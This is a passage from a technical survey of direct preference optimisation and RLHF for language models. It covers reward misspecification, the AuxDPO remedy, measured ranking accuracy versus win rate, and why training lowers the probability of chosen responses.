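A positive margin can also mislead. A policy may give a refusal higher probability than the harmful answer it is paired with and still produce harmful answers in one conversation out of a hundred. The total probability of harmful answers matters more than which of two particular texts is more probable.

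### When the policy cannot represent the rewards

A real language model cannot give arbitrary probabilities to all responses, because even billions of parameters are few compared with the number of possible prompts and responses. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show that this limit alone can cause a model that minimises the DPO loss to reverse a preference, even with unlimited labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

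Each setting of a policy's parameters corresponds to one set of implicit rewards. Taken together, these are all the reward functions that the policy can express. Gopalan and colleagues prove that minimising the DPO loss selects the one that makes the following sum smallest:

sum over all compared pairs of n × KL(true preference ‖ implied preference)

Here n is the number of times the dataset compares two responses. The true preference is the probability that a judge prefers one of them to the other, and the implied preference is the same probability calculated from the implicit rewards. Minimising the sum gives a projection, meaning the reward function closest to the true one among those the policy can express, with frequent comparisons counting for more. If the policy can express the true rewards, the minimum is zero and DPO finds the RLHF policy. Otherwise, some comparisons must fit badly,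 and the values of n determine which ones.

Their example has a single prompt and three responses with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to

e^θ, e^−θ and 1

The reference policy has θ = 0, so each response has a probability of one third and the mean reward is 1. A positive θ makes response 1 more probable and response 2 less probable, and a negative θ does the reverse. No value of θ can raise the probabilities of both relative to that of response 3, as the rewards would require.

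If nearly all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, the minimum lies close to βθ = 1, because the true reward gap between them is 1 and the implicit gap is βθ. At β = 10, θ is about 0.1. Response 1 rises to 36.7%, and response 2, the best of the three, falls to 30.1%. The mean reward drops from 1 to about 0.97. The implicit rewards correspond to 88% of judges preferring response 1 to response 2, but only 27% do.

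If most comparisons are instead between responses 1 and 2, the best response becomes more probable. The implicit reward gap between these two is 2βθ and the true gap is −1, so θ = −0.05. The table adds two other mixtures of comparisons and the RLHF solution, all calculated from the same formulas at β = 10. The last column is the mean reward minus the KL penalty, and the reference policy scores 1 in both of the last two columns.

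| Comparisons in the data | θ | Probability of the best response | Mean reward | RLHF objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly 1 and 3 | 0.10 | 30.1% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Mostly 1 and 2 | −0.05 | 35.0% | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| Mostly 2 and 3 | −0.20 | 40.2% | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| All three pairs equally often | −0.04 | 34.8% | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | −0.05 | 35.1% | 1.02 | 1.01 |

Data that mostly compare responses 2 and 3 move the policy in the right direction but too far. The mean reward rises to 1.07, but the KL penalty subtracts 0.13, so the policy scores lower than the reference policy on the objective that DPO is supposed to optimise.

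A β of 10 is far above the values in common use and understates the damage. At β = 0.1, data that mostly compare responses 1 and 3 would give θ = 10 and put almost all the probability on response 1. The mean reward would hardly differ from its starting value of 1. RLHF with the same one-parameter policy would put almost all the probability on response 2 and reach a mean reward of nearly 2.

The example represents a language model with only three responses and one parameter, while Fisch and colleagues assume a separate parameter for each response. A large model resembles both in part, because it typically has many more parameters than its dataset has pairs but far fewer than there are possible responses. It may therefore be able to fit every training label while having little freedom over what happens to responses outside the data. The harm in the example arises this way, since comparisons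 between responses 1 and 3 determine what happens to response 2.

### AuxDPO

RLHF works with the same limited policy, yet in the example it moves in the right direction. Gopalan and colleagues explain why with an approximation that holds when β is large and the policy stays close to the reference policy. The RLHF solution then depends on the rewards only through one quantity:

average of r(x, y) × ∇ log π_ref(y | x) over the reference policy's responses

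Two reward functions with the same average lead to the same policy, so changing the rewards by amounts that average to zero does not change the RLHF solution.

Their remedy, AuxDPO, uses this freedom by adding an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of every response in the training data and training the offsets together with the policy. A penalty keeps the average of offset times gradient close to zero. The offsets can then account for the part of the rewards that the policy cannot express, and the policy fits the rest.

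In the three-response example, the offsets satisfy this constraint if responses 1 and 2 have the same offset. The true rewards split accordingly:

[1, 2, 0] = [−0.5, 0.5, 0] + [1.5, 1.5, 0]

The policy can represent the first part by setting βθ = −0.5, and the offsets supply the second. This gives θ = −0.05, close to the RLHF solution, even if most comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. The data must still contain some comparisons that involve response 2, because without them the offsets could fit every label by themselves and θ could take any value.

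Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on two Llama models (8 billion and 1 billion parameters) and Qwen3-0.6B. They used RewardBench 2, a set of about 1,870 prompts with chosen and rejected responses, and MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,000 multiple-choice questions that they turned into pairs of right and wrong answers. In one setting they trained and tested on different parts of the same benchmark. In the other they trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested on the benchmarks.

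AuxDPO produced a larger increase than DPO in the share of pairs with the chosen response ahead in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and setting. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench 2, AuxDPO raised the share by 32% over the untrained model, compared with 14% for DPO. For Qwen3-0.6B in the same setting, AuxDPO raised the share by 18%, while DPO reduced it by 8%. IPO did better than AuxDPO in at least one case, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback and tested on MMLU-Pro.

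These figures measure rankings, but the larger Llama model also generated better answers. The table shows how often it answered MMLU-Pro questions correctly. DPO-Positive is a 2024 variant of DPO by Pal and colleagues that penalises a fall in the chosen response's probability.

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
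| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPO-Positive | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

The gains are large, but they may not come from repairing the policy's limits. If those limits are the problem, AuxDPO should help most when few parameters are trainable. Gopalan and colleagues varied the number of trainable parameters, averaging over 20 random seeds, and report a significant advantage when they trained only the last layer or a small adapter. However, the advantage is also large in the results above, which come from training all the parameters.

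The theory also fits such models less well. It allows nonzero offsets because there are more possible responses than parameters, but in practice offsets exist only for responses in the data, and there are usually fewer of those than parameters. If the gradients of those responses are linearly independent, only zero offsets satisfy the constraint exactly, and AuxDPO becomes DPO. The actual loss merely penalises violations, so the weight of the penalty determines how much the offsets can do. They might then help in another way, such as by absorbing noisy labels that the policy would otherwise have to fit.

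### When RLHF's reward model is the weak part

RLHF avoids the reversal in the three-response example because it has the true rewards. In practice it has to learn them, and its reward model can be too limited as well. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyses which method performs better when both have unlimited data and perfect optimisation, scoring each policy by the RLHF objective with the true rewards.

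| | Reward model can represent the true rewards | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy cannot | RLHF at least as good | either can be better |

If only the policy is too limited, RLHF learns the true rewards and then finds the best policy available. DPO can miss that policy, and Shi and colleagues prove that labelling fresh responses from the current policy during training does not always close the gap. If only the reward model is too limited, RLHF optimises the wrong rewards, while DPO avoids this error because it has no separate reward model. If the policy and reward model are limited in exactly the same way, the two methods perform equally well.

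Shi and colleagues argue that, at a given size, a policy is more likely than a reward model to be unable to represent the function it needs. A reward model only has to score a finished response. A policy that writes one token at a time must account at every token for the rewards of all the continuations the reference policy might produce from there, which is a more complicated function.

It can also take more data to learn. The paper analyses a task with two-token responses in which only k of d features affect the reward for the first token. With n comparisons, the squared error of DPO's implicit rewards shrinks in proportion to d/n, while that of a reward model can shrink in proportion to (k log d)/n. For 10 relevant features out of 1,000, the reward model's error would be about a fourteenth of DPO's, ignoring constants. But the faster rate requires an estimator that searches for the relevant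 features directly, which takes a lot of computation. A second estimator needs less computation, but its error bound is proportional to the square root of (k log d)/n. The lower limit on DPO's error applies only when n is roughly d² or more, and for samples that large the second estimator's bound is no better than DPO's rate. The proof therefore establishes an advantage only for the estimator that searches directly.

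Small experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) match the main predictions. Shi and colleagues took the true rewards from an existing reward model and repeated each run with three seeds. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true rewards, it did better than a version of DPO that labels fresh responses. When they trained the whole policy but only the last layers of RLHF's reward model, DPO did better. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, an explicit reward model learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards did as the data became scarcer.

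## How often models rank the rejected response higher, and whether it matters

Applying the formula for DPO's optimum to real votes at a typical β gives a policy that favours the chosen response on most pairs, but actual models often favour it on only about half.

### Open models from 2024

Chen and colleagues tested 14 open models on six preference datasets, using 1,000 random examples from each. The models range from GPT-2, which has had no preference training, to chat models tuned with DPO or RLHF. For four of the chat models, they compared the measured ranking accuracy with that of a policy that optimises the DPO or RLHF objective perfectly. This ideal accuracy depends on the share of judges who prefer each response, so they calculated it on a part of the Alpaca Farm dataset for which four people had rated every pair.

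| Model | Ranking accuracy | Median ideal | Length-normalised accuracy | Median ideal, length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

Chen and colleagues call the shortfall an "alignment gap" and put it at 19 to 59 percentage points.

However, the ideal accuracies without length normalisation look too high. They are medians over five values of β from 0.01 to 10. Raising β can only lower the ideal accuracy, so the median should be the value at β = 1. At β = 1, a three-to-one vote moves the margin by 1.1 units. A unanimous vote moves it by 6.9, because Chen and colleagues treat four votes out of four as a preference of about 99.9%. Zephyr's checkpoint before DPO training misranks 58.5% of these pairs. Shifts this small could correct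 nearly all of these errors only if almost every one were below 7 units, but margins between whole responses are often tens of units.

At β = 0.1 the shifts are 11 and 69, and an ideal above 90% is much more plausible. Even then, four unanimous votes are weak evidence that 99.9% of people prefer a response, because four random judges would all choose it about half the time if only 84% of people preferred it. The gap is probably large at common settings, but 99% is not a reliable benchmark for measuring it.

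A more telling comparison is between Zephyr before and after DPO, since Chen and colleagues measured both versions.

| Dataset | Before DPO | After DPO | Before, length-normalised | After, length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (test) | 46.2% | 46.5% | 49.5% | 50.9% |
| Stanford Human Preferences (test) | 23.5% | 23.4% | 43.9% | 42.5% |
| Alpaca Farm | 41.5% | 42.1% | 54.5% | 54.3% |
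| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J | 78.9% | 79.6% | 94.3% | 95.1% |

No figure changes by more than 1.4 points, which is about the size of the sampling error. But Zephyr's DPO data came from UltraFeedback, so these four datasets test only how well the training generalised to other pairs. On UltraFeedback, Chen and colleagues used a harder test, in which a model had to rank all four responses to a prompt in the right order. Random guessing would succeed 4.2% of the time (1 in 24). Zephyr scored 1.5% before DPO and 1.8% after.

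Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned several pretrained models on chosen responses alone, and ranking accuracy did not rise significantly. They find this unsurprising, because such training gives a model no information about which of two responses is better.

### How much of this is length?

Without length normalisation, ranking accuracy hardly depends on the model. On the test split of Stanford Human Preferences, which consists of Reddit comments labelled largely by upvotes, all 14 models score between 23.1% and 24.8%. On the HH-RLHF test split, they score between 45.5% and 46.7%. GPT-2 ranks the Reddit pairs slightly better than Zephyr does after DPO. Since the measure does not distinguish these two models, it must mostly reflect some property of the texts, probably their length.

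If each token has an average log-probability of −0.5, 50 extra tokens lower the chosen response's total log-probability by 25. To still rank that response higher, the model would have to assign its other tokens much higher probabilities than the rejected response's tokens. For Zephyr after DPO, dividing each response's log-probability by its length raises ranking accuracy from 23% to 43% on the Reddit pairs and from 42% to 54% on Alpaca Farm.

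Length therefore helps explain why the raw figures fall below 50%. After normalising for length, however, the 14 models still score only 49.5% to 52.9% on HH-RLHF and 49.8% to 55.6% on Alpaca Farm, so length does not explain why they fail to rise far above 50%. The exception is Synthetic Instruct GPT-J, where even GPT-2 reaches 82% after normalisation, so its rejected responses must be easy to recognise without preference training.

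Length normalisation may also overcorrect. Later tokens in a long response are often easier to predict because earlier ones have established the subject and style, and this raises the average log-probability per token. Neither the raw nor the normalised measure isolates what a model has learned about quality. A fairer test would compare responses of equal length.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

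Two newer sets of measurements use Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, so they add more about newer training methods than about newer models. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on example conversations, then trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback for one epoch at β = 0.01. On held-out pairs, the model's ranking accuracy without length normalisation was 55.9%. Their DPO variant, HyPO, which clips negative reference margins to zero, reached 60.4% from the same checkpoint with the same settings.

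*AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) reports higher figures with the same base model and the same datasets for both stages. Ranking accuracy on UltraFeedback was 64.7% for DPO and 78.1% for Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO; Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024). SimPO drops the reference policy and trains on length-normalised log-probabilities.

The scoring method may explain part of the difference. Deng and colleagues define ranking accuracy by raw probabilities, but their analysis treats a positive length-normalised margin as equivalent to a correct raw ranking. The two can differ. For example, if a chosen response of 200 tokens has a log-probability of −100 and a rejected response of 100 tokens has one of −80, the chosen response scores 20 lower in total but higher per token, at −0.5 against −0.8.

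Measured without length normalisation, Yuan and colleagues' SimPO-trained Llama-3-8B still favoured the rejected response on about 45% of UltraFeedback's training pairs, roughly twice the error rate that Deng and colleagues report for SimPO. SimPO optimises the length-normalised margin, so a model could do well on that measure and poorly on the raw one.

Deng and colleagues also tested their models on RM-Bench, a benchmark that separates a response's quality from its style. The table breaks down DPO's accuracy by how the chosen response's style compares with the rejected one's.

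| Starting model | Better style | Same style | Worse style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 89.8% | 58.7% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 91.6% | 57.4% | 15.0% |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 91.3% | 55.5% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 89.6% | 55.4% | 15.1% |

The models average about 54%, but they strongly prefer one kind of style and misrank more than four pairs in five when the rejected response has it. Deng and colleagues attribute this to DPO overfitting easy patterns and underfitting the pairs it misranks. However, style alone could produce much the same pattern if the training labels also favoured well-presented answers. SimPO does only slightly better, ranking 18% to 24% of pairs correctly in the last column.

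### How often the reference policy starts out wrong

Yuan and colleagues tested whether a better reference policy avoids pessimistic pairs. They computed the reference margin for each of the roughly 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback's training split, using the pretrained, fine-tuned and SimPO-trained versions of Llama-3-8B. The stronger references were pessimistic less often, but the strongest was still pessimistic on 45% of pairs, the share given above.

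Some of these pairs may be mislabelled. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the reference policy can be right when a label is noisy, and that pushing harder against the policy would then amplify the noise. The number of pessimistic pairs is therefore an upper limit on the number that need correction.

Yang and colleagues report a similar figure for Llama-3-8B-Instruct but interpret it differently. At β = 0.1, 45.5% of pairs violate their condition that δ_ref exceed −Δr/β, so even RLHF's optimum would not favour the chosen response for these pairs. They conclude that the problem is "far from a corner case" and that DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives on nearly half the data. The second conclusion does not follow, as the previous section showed, and the frequency also needs scrutiny.

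In Yang and colleagues' data, Δr/β averages 0.20, while δ_ref has a standard deviation of 46.69. If the margins follow a normal distribution, lowering the threshold from 0 to −0.20 reclassifies fewer than 0.2% of pairs, so the violation rate is essentially the share of pairs with a negative reference margin. Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself generated the responses in these pairs, so a reference policy whose likelihoods were unrelated to quality would produce a rate of about 50%.

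The tiny average for Δr/β depends on the scale of the reward scores. At β = 0.1, it corresponds to a reward gap of 0.02, which under the Bradley-Terry model would mean that judges prefer the chosen response only 50.5% of the time. That is hard to believe for a dataset that pairs high-scoring responses with low-scoring ones. A reward model can rank responses well even if its scores span a narrow range, but its score differences then need rescaling to give Bradley-Terry preferences.

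The next table shows how much this matters if the reference margins are normally distributed, with the reported spread and a mean that reproduces the 45.5%, and every pair has the same reward gap.

| Share of judges who prefer the chosen response | Reward gap | Δr/β at β = 0.1 | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 0.02 | 0.2 | 45.5% |
| 73% | 1 | 10 | 37% |
| 90% | 2.2 | 22 | 28% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 46 | 14% |

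With a reward gap of 1, lowering β to 0.01 would reduce the rate from 37% to about 1%. The 45.5% is a reasonable estimate of how often this reference policy is pessimistic, but a poor guide to how often RLHF's optimum would rank the rejected response higher.

### Reference policies made worse on purpose

Yang and colleagues deliberately worsened reference policies by fine-tuning them for one epoch on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the dataset. This raised the share of pairs with a negative reference margin to 53.2%, 56.9% and 60.1% respectively. The violation rates were almost identical, at 52.9%, 56.8% and 60.0%, again because the reward term is so small.

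These percentages appear to cover the whole dataset, including the pairs whose rejected responses the model had just learned to imitate, so they could make the references look worse than they were on the pairs later used for DPO. If fine-tuning had no effect on those remaining pairs, about 45.7% of them would still be pessimistic, and the imitated pairs would have to be 83%, 83% and 82% pessimistic to produce the three totals. Such similar figures are what one would expect if fine-tuning mainly affected the imitated pairs, but they don't prove it. Reporting the percentages separately for the two groups would settle the question.

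Under DPO, many pairs remained in region U, just below zero. When Yang and colleagues trained from the same references with Constrained Preference Optimization, which adds a positive margin to the target, the share in U dropped rapidly after its peak. This suggests that the pairs DPO left in U can be corrected. But Constrained Preference Optimization also keeps the gradient weights larger, so it can move a policy further in the same number of steps. A longer DPO run might also have moved more of these pairs out of U.

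The decline in the share can also mislead. A pair leaves U when its absolute margin rises above zero, which corrects the ranking, but it also leaves if that margin falls back below the reference margin, with the ranking still wrong. Plotting ranking accuracy on the same pairs would distinguish the two cases.

The experiment also does not isolate the effect of misranking on the quality of a model's answers. Fine-tuning on rejected responses worsens the checkpoint DPO starts from, and using a larger share of the pairs for fine-tuning leaves fewer for DPO. Yang and colleagues state that stronger corruption led to worse DPO performance, but the decline was not steady. As the corrupted share rose, DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses a model as the judge, went from 17.2% to 15.5% and then to 16.0%.

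### Ranking accuracy and win rate

Those win rates evaluate the text a model writes, while ranking accuracy evaluates how it scores two existing texts. A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a baseline's, and the length-controlled version adjusts for judges' tendency to favour long answers. Chen and colleagues point out that a model could classify preference pairs very well and still write poor text.

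In one experiment, researchers tracked ranking accuracy and win rate while training Pythia-2.8B with DPO on HH-RLHF. At successive checkpoints, the model answered 500 prompts from the training set, and GPT-4 compared its answers with those of the reference policy. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training. As the weights moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The loss on held-out data was still decreasing at that point, so a developer watching only the loss would have missed the fall in win rate.

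In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues changed how much the reference policy counts:

loss = −log σ( β (δ_θ − γ δ_ref) )

Setting γ = 1 gives DPO, and γ = 0 removes the reference margin. From the first step, a lower γ puts more weight on pessimistic pairs, which are those the reference policy ranks wrongly. For a reference margin of −50 and β = 0.1, the initial gradient weight is 0.993 at γ = 0, 0.5 at γ = 1 and 0.0067 at γ = 2.

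Chen and colleagues trained models with nine values of γ from 0 to 2. At γ = 1.25 and above, ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that widening the margins too far from the reference policy damages writing abilities the model acquired in pretraining. That explanation is plausible but untested, and the evidence comes from one small model and one dataset.

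Comparisons between training methods on newer models give mixed results. Each cell below shows the ranking accuracy on UltraFeedback that Deng and colleagues report, followed by the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Their own method, AMaPO, extends SimPO with a target margin that adapts to each pair.

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | AMaPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 69.7%, 15.1% | 78.0%, 21.5% | 79.3%, 24.3% |
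| Llama-3-8B, base | 64.7%, 18.2% | 78.1%, 22.0% | 77.3%, 26.4% |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 82.2%, 26.8% | 81.4%, 32.1% | 82.9%, 34.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 79.2%, 40.3% | 84.5%, 44.7% | 84.0%, 46.1% |

For the two base models, the large gains in ranking accuracy over DPO come with clear gains in win rate. Smaller differences in ranking accuracy predict little about win rate. On the instruct version of Mistral, DPO ranks pairs slightly better than SimPO, but its win rate is 5 points lower. AMaPO has the highest win rate in every row, yet SimPO ranks pairs better in two of them. Ranking accuracy is even less useful for comparing different starting models. With DPO, the instruct version of Mistral has a higher ranking accuracy than that of Llama but a much lower win rate.

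Yuan and colleagues' results also suggest that ranking accuracy measures only part of what matters. Adding a small loss that raises the probability of chosen responses lifted DPO's ranking accuracy from 55.9% to 56.3% and its length-controlled win rate from 24.3% to 26.1%. HyPO raised the two figures to 60.4% and 28.8%. All three models started from the same checkpoint, and they rank in the same order on both measures. But the added loss achieved 40% of HyPO's gain over DPO in win rate with less than a tenth of its gain in ranking accuracy.

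Ranking accuracy and win rate can move together even under strong optimisation. Deng and colleagues trained the Llama-3-8B base model using AMaPO with different values of β, which scales both the log-probabilities and the adaptive margin. As β increased, both measures rose, peaked at around β = 3 and then fell. The most common likelihood of the chosen responses also declined as β increased, which neither ranking accuracy nor the margin would show. Deng and colleagues link this decline to the eventual drop in performance.

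## Why the chosen response loses probability

As the first example showed, the DPO loss does not change when the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both rise or fall by the same amount, so it does not constrain their overall level.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that many policies can minimise the DPO loss. A policy that minimises the loss still does so if, for a given prompt, the probabilities of all the responses in the data are multiplied by one common factor and the remaining probability is distributed over other responses in any way. If the data contain only one pair for that prompt, and its two responses have a combined probability of 2%, the factor can be anything between 0 and 50.

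The same invariance would also allow both responses to become more probable. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) recorded some runs where both probabilities rose and others where both fell, using a dataset of Reddit summaries. (This is not the Yuan group that proposed HyPO.) The invariance therefore explains why the loss doesn't prevent a fall, but not why falls are so common.

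### The same loss from a weaker penalty

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, make the problem look worse. RLHF penalises the policy for departing from the reference policy on any response. Suppose the penalty covers only the responses that the dataset contains for the prompt, usually two:

average of r(x, y) − β × sum over responses in the data of π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

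Setting the derivative to zero for a response in the data gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β + λ

where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Both β and λ are the same for the two responses of a pair, so they cancel in the Bradley-Terry model, and what remains is the ordinary DPO loss. The loss therefore corresponds to two objectives, and the second places no restraint on the policy outside the data.

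The optima of the second objective are unattractive. Probability outside the data costs nothing, so the best policy puts all of it on the outside response with the highest reward, r_max. This makes λ equal to r_max, and each response in the data ends up with

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( (r(x, y) − r_max)/β − 1 )

If some outside response has a reward at least as high as both responses in the data, the exponent is −1 or lower, and both lose probability by a factor of at least e (about 2.7). At β = 0.1, a chosen response whose reward is 1 below r_max becomes about 60,000 times less probable. Pipano and colleagues call the assumption about rewards mild, and it is hard to dispute because the outside response can be any other possible text.

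But the result does not prove that DPO reaches such a policy. The RLHF optimum and every other policy in the family that Kim and colleagues describe minimise the same loss. The loss contains no information about which outside response has the highest reward, so its gradient cannot direct the policy towards that response. The starting point of training and the way the model's parameters connect the responses determine which minimiser training approaches.

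### One pair with independent logits

A language model computes a score for every possible next token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Suppose that both responses are single tokens and that every logit is a separate parameter. A DPO step then raises the chosen token's logit, lowers the rejected token's logit by the same amount and leaves the others alone. With π_c and π_r for the current probabilities of the two tokens, the log-probabilities change at these rates per unit of logit:

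- chosen token: 1 − π_c + π_r
- rejected token: −1 − π_c + π_r
- every other token: π_r − π_c

The first rate is never negative, because π_c cannot exceed 1. Large steps can't lower the chosen token's probability either, since its logit is the only one that rises.

Longer responses behave the same way if the model has separate logits for every possible prefix. Tokens before the first difference cancel out of the margin, and training only raises the probability of every later token in the chosen response. For a single pair, displacement therefore requires parameters that affect more than one token or position.

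With independent logits, the policy also need not end up at the optimum of the weaker penalty. If judges split 73 to 27 and β = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a relative margin of 10. Training from the reference policy reaches this margin by raising the chosen logit by 5 and lowering the rejected one by 5, so the chosen token gains probability.

### A toy case with a shared hidden state

A real model computes every logit from the same hidden state h, a list of numbers that the network's layers produce from the prompt and the preceding tokens. Each token in the vocabulary has an output vector of the same length as h, and its logit is the inner product of the two. Any change to h therefore changes many logits at once.

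In a simple example, a model has three tokens and two-dimensional vectors, and training changes only the hidden state. The output vectors are (1, 0) for No, (1, −1) for Never and (−1, 2) for Yes. The model starts with a probability of 0.8 for No and 0.1 each for Never and Yes, which corresponds to a hidden state of about (3.1, 2.1). In the training pair, No is the chosen response and Never is the rejected one.

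The gradient of the margin with respect to h is the difference between the two output vectors, (1, 0) − (1, −1) = (0, 1). Moving h by one unit in this direction changes the logits of No, Never and Yes by 0, −1 and +2. The average of these changes, weighted by the starting probabilities, is 0.1. Subtracting this average from each change gives the initial rates at which the log-probabilities change, which are −0.1 for No, −1.1 for Never and +1.9 for Yes.

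The margin grows, which lowers the loss, but the chosen token becomes less likely and the token with the opposite meaning gains the most probability. The direction of the gradient never changes here, so the effect of further training is easy to calculate. The losses below are for β = 0.1.

| Relative margin | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Yes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.693 |
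| 1 | 51% | 2.3% | 47% | 0.644 |
| 2 | 13% | 0.2% | 87% | 0.598 |
| 3 | 1.9% | 0.01% | 98% | 0.554 |

The policy ranks the pair correctly in every row, so neither reward accuracy nor ranking accuracy would reveal a problem.

The vectors for No and Never have the same first coordinate, which might represent something the words share, such as negation. Subtracting one vector from the other removes this coordinate. The remaining direction is close to that of Yes but at right angles to the vector for No, so moving along it does not change the logit of No.

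### The theory for one token

Razin and colleagues analyse this mechanism in general. They treat every hidden state as a free parameter, train the output vectors as well, and assume infinitely small steps. For one pair of single-token responses, they prove that the chosen token's log-probability changes at a rate of βw times the sum of five terms, where w is the gradient weight from earlier and W_z is the output vector of token z:

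1. (1 − π_c) ‖W_c‖²
2. π_r ‖W_r‖²
3. (1 − π_c + π_r) ‖h‖²
4. −(1 − π_c + π_r) ⟨W_c, W_r⟩
5. −(sum over all other tokens z of π_z ⟨W_z, W_c − W_r⟩)

Here ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector and ⟨ , ⟩ is an inner product. The three terms with squared lengths raise the chosen token's probability. The last two can lower it, one when the two output vectors are alike and the other when probable tokens lie in the direction of their difference. In the toy case the ‖h‖² term is missing because the output vectors are frozen, and the other terms sum to 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.3 − 0.2 = −0.1.

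A second theorem covers the tokens outside the pair. The log-probability of each such token z changes by an amount proportional to ⟨W_z, W_c − W_r⟩, plus a constant that is the same for all of them. For Yes this inner product is 2. Output vectors often encode meaning along consistent directions, so Razin and colleagues use this result to explain why probability can move to words unrelated or opposite in meaning to the chosen one. They saw this happen when they trained real models on a single prompt.

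The paper summarises its first theorem by saying that displacement grows with the similarity of the two responses, but similarity alone cannot cause a net fall if the two output vectors have the same length. Their inner product cannot exceed that length squared, so similarity can at most reduce the sum of the first two terms to zero. A net fall also requires other tokens that lie in the direction of the difference between the two vectors. In the toy case, the sum is +0.1 before the contribution from Yes. If the two vectors are identical, the pair does not move the hidden state at all.

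The ‖h‖² term comes from training the output vectors, and it is exactly the effect of independent logits, scaled up. In the toy case ‖h‖² is about 14, so this term would add about 4.2 and No would at first gain probability. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token can never lose probability if the hidden state is frozen and only the output vectors change. Displacement therefore depends on how far a step moves the hidden state compared with the output vectors. In a real transformer all the lower layers help move the hidden state, which may be why displacement occurs despite the upward push from the ‖h‖² term, but we cannot tell from the simplified model which effect is larger.

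### From whole responses to the CHES score

With longer responses, the hidden states at different positions also matter. The gradient of a response's log-probability with respect to the output vectors is a sum over the response's tokens, in which each token contributes its prediction error multiplied by the hidden state from which the model predicted it. The prediction error has one entry per vocabulary token. For the token that occurs, the entry is 1 minus its predicted probability, and for every other token it is the negative of that token's predicted probability.

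The effect of one response's gradient on another response is the inner product of two such sums. Multiplying them out gives one term for every pair of positions, so the chosen response's log-probability changes at a rate of βw times

sum of a(k, k′) ⟨h_c,k , h_c,k′⟩ − sum of b(k, k′) ⟨h_c,k , h_r,k′⟩ + terms from the output vectors

The first sum runs over pairs of positions within the chosen response, and the second over pairs with one position in each response. The coefficients a and b are inner products of the prediction errors at the two positions and lie between −2 and 2. A coefficient is positive when the two positions need similar corrections, for example because the same token occurs at both and the model gave it too little probability each time. When a coefficient in the second sum is positive, lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the chosen one,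 to the extent that their hidden states are alike.

Razin and colleagues found that the coefficients are mostly positive across several models and datasets. They set all of them to 1 and drop the terms from the output vectors. The double sums then collapse into inner products of totals. Writing H_c and H_r for the sums of the hidden states over each response, they define the centered hidden embedding similarity as

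CHES = ⟨H_c, H_r⟩ − ‖H_c‖²

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's log-probability. Computing the score takes only a forward pass over the data, without any training.

The CHES score relies on substantial simplifications. The theorem already assumes free hidden states, tiny steps and a single pair. The score also sets the coefficients to 1, which gives the same weight to a surprising token as to one the model predicts with near certainty, where the prediction error is almost zero. It also omits the output-vector terms, so it misses the mechanism of the toy case. Two single-token responses share the hidden state of their prompt, so their CHES score is ‖h‖² − ‖h‖² = 0, however similar the tokens are.

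Length affects the score strongly. Suppose every hidden state had an inner product of 1 with every other. A chosen response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 150 would score 15,000 − 10,000 = 5,000, and swapping the two lengths would give 15,000 − 22,500 = −7,500. This is not far from reality: Razin and colleagues report that over 99% of the inner products between different responses' hidden states are positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. They therefore define a length-normalised version, with L_c and L_r for the numbers of tokens:

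normalised CHES = ⟨H_c, H_r⟩ / (L_c L_r) − ‖H_c‖² / L_c²

In the example, this is zero for both orders. Testing the score means checking whether it predicts displacement in full training runs, where none of the assumptions holds exactly.

### Gradient entanglement

The condition of Yuan, Zeng and colleagues makes no assumption about the model's architecture. Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities with respect to all the parameters. A small DPO step moves the parameters along g_c − g_r, which changes the log-probabilities by amounts proportional to

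- chosen response: ‖g_c‖² − ⟨g_c, g_r⟩
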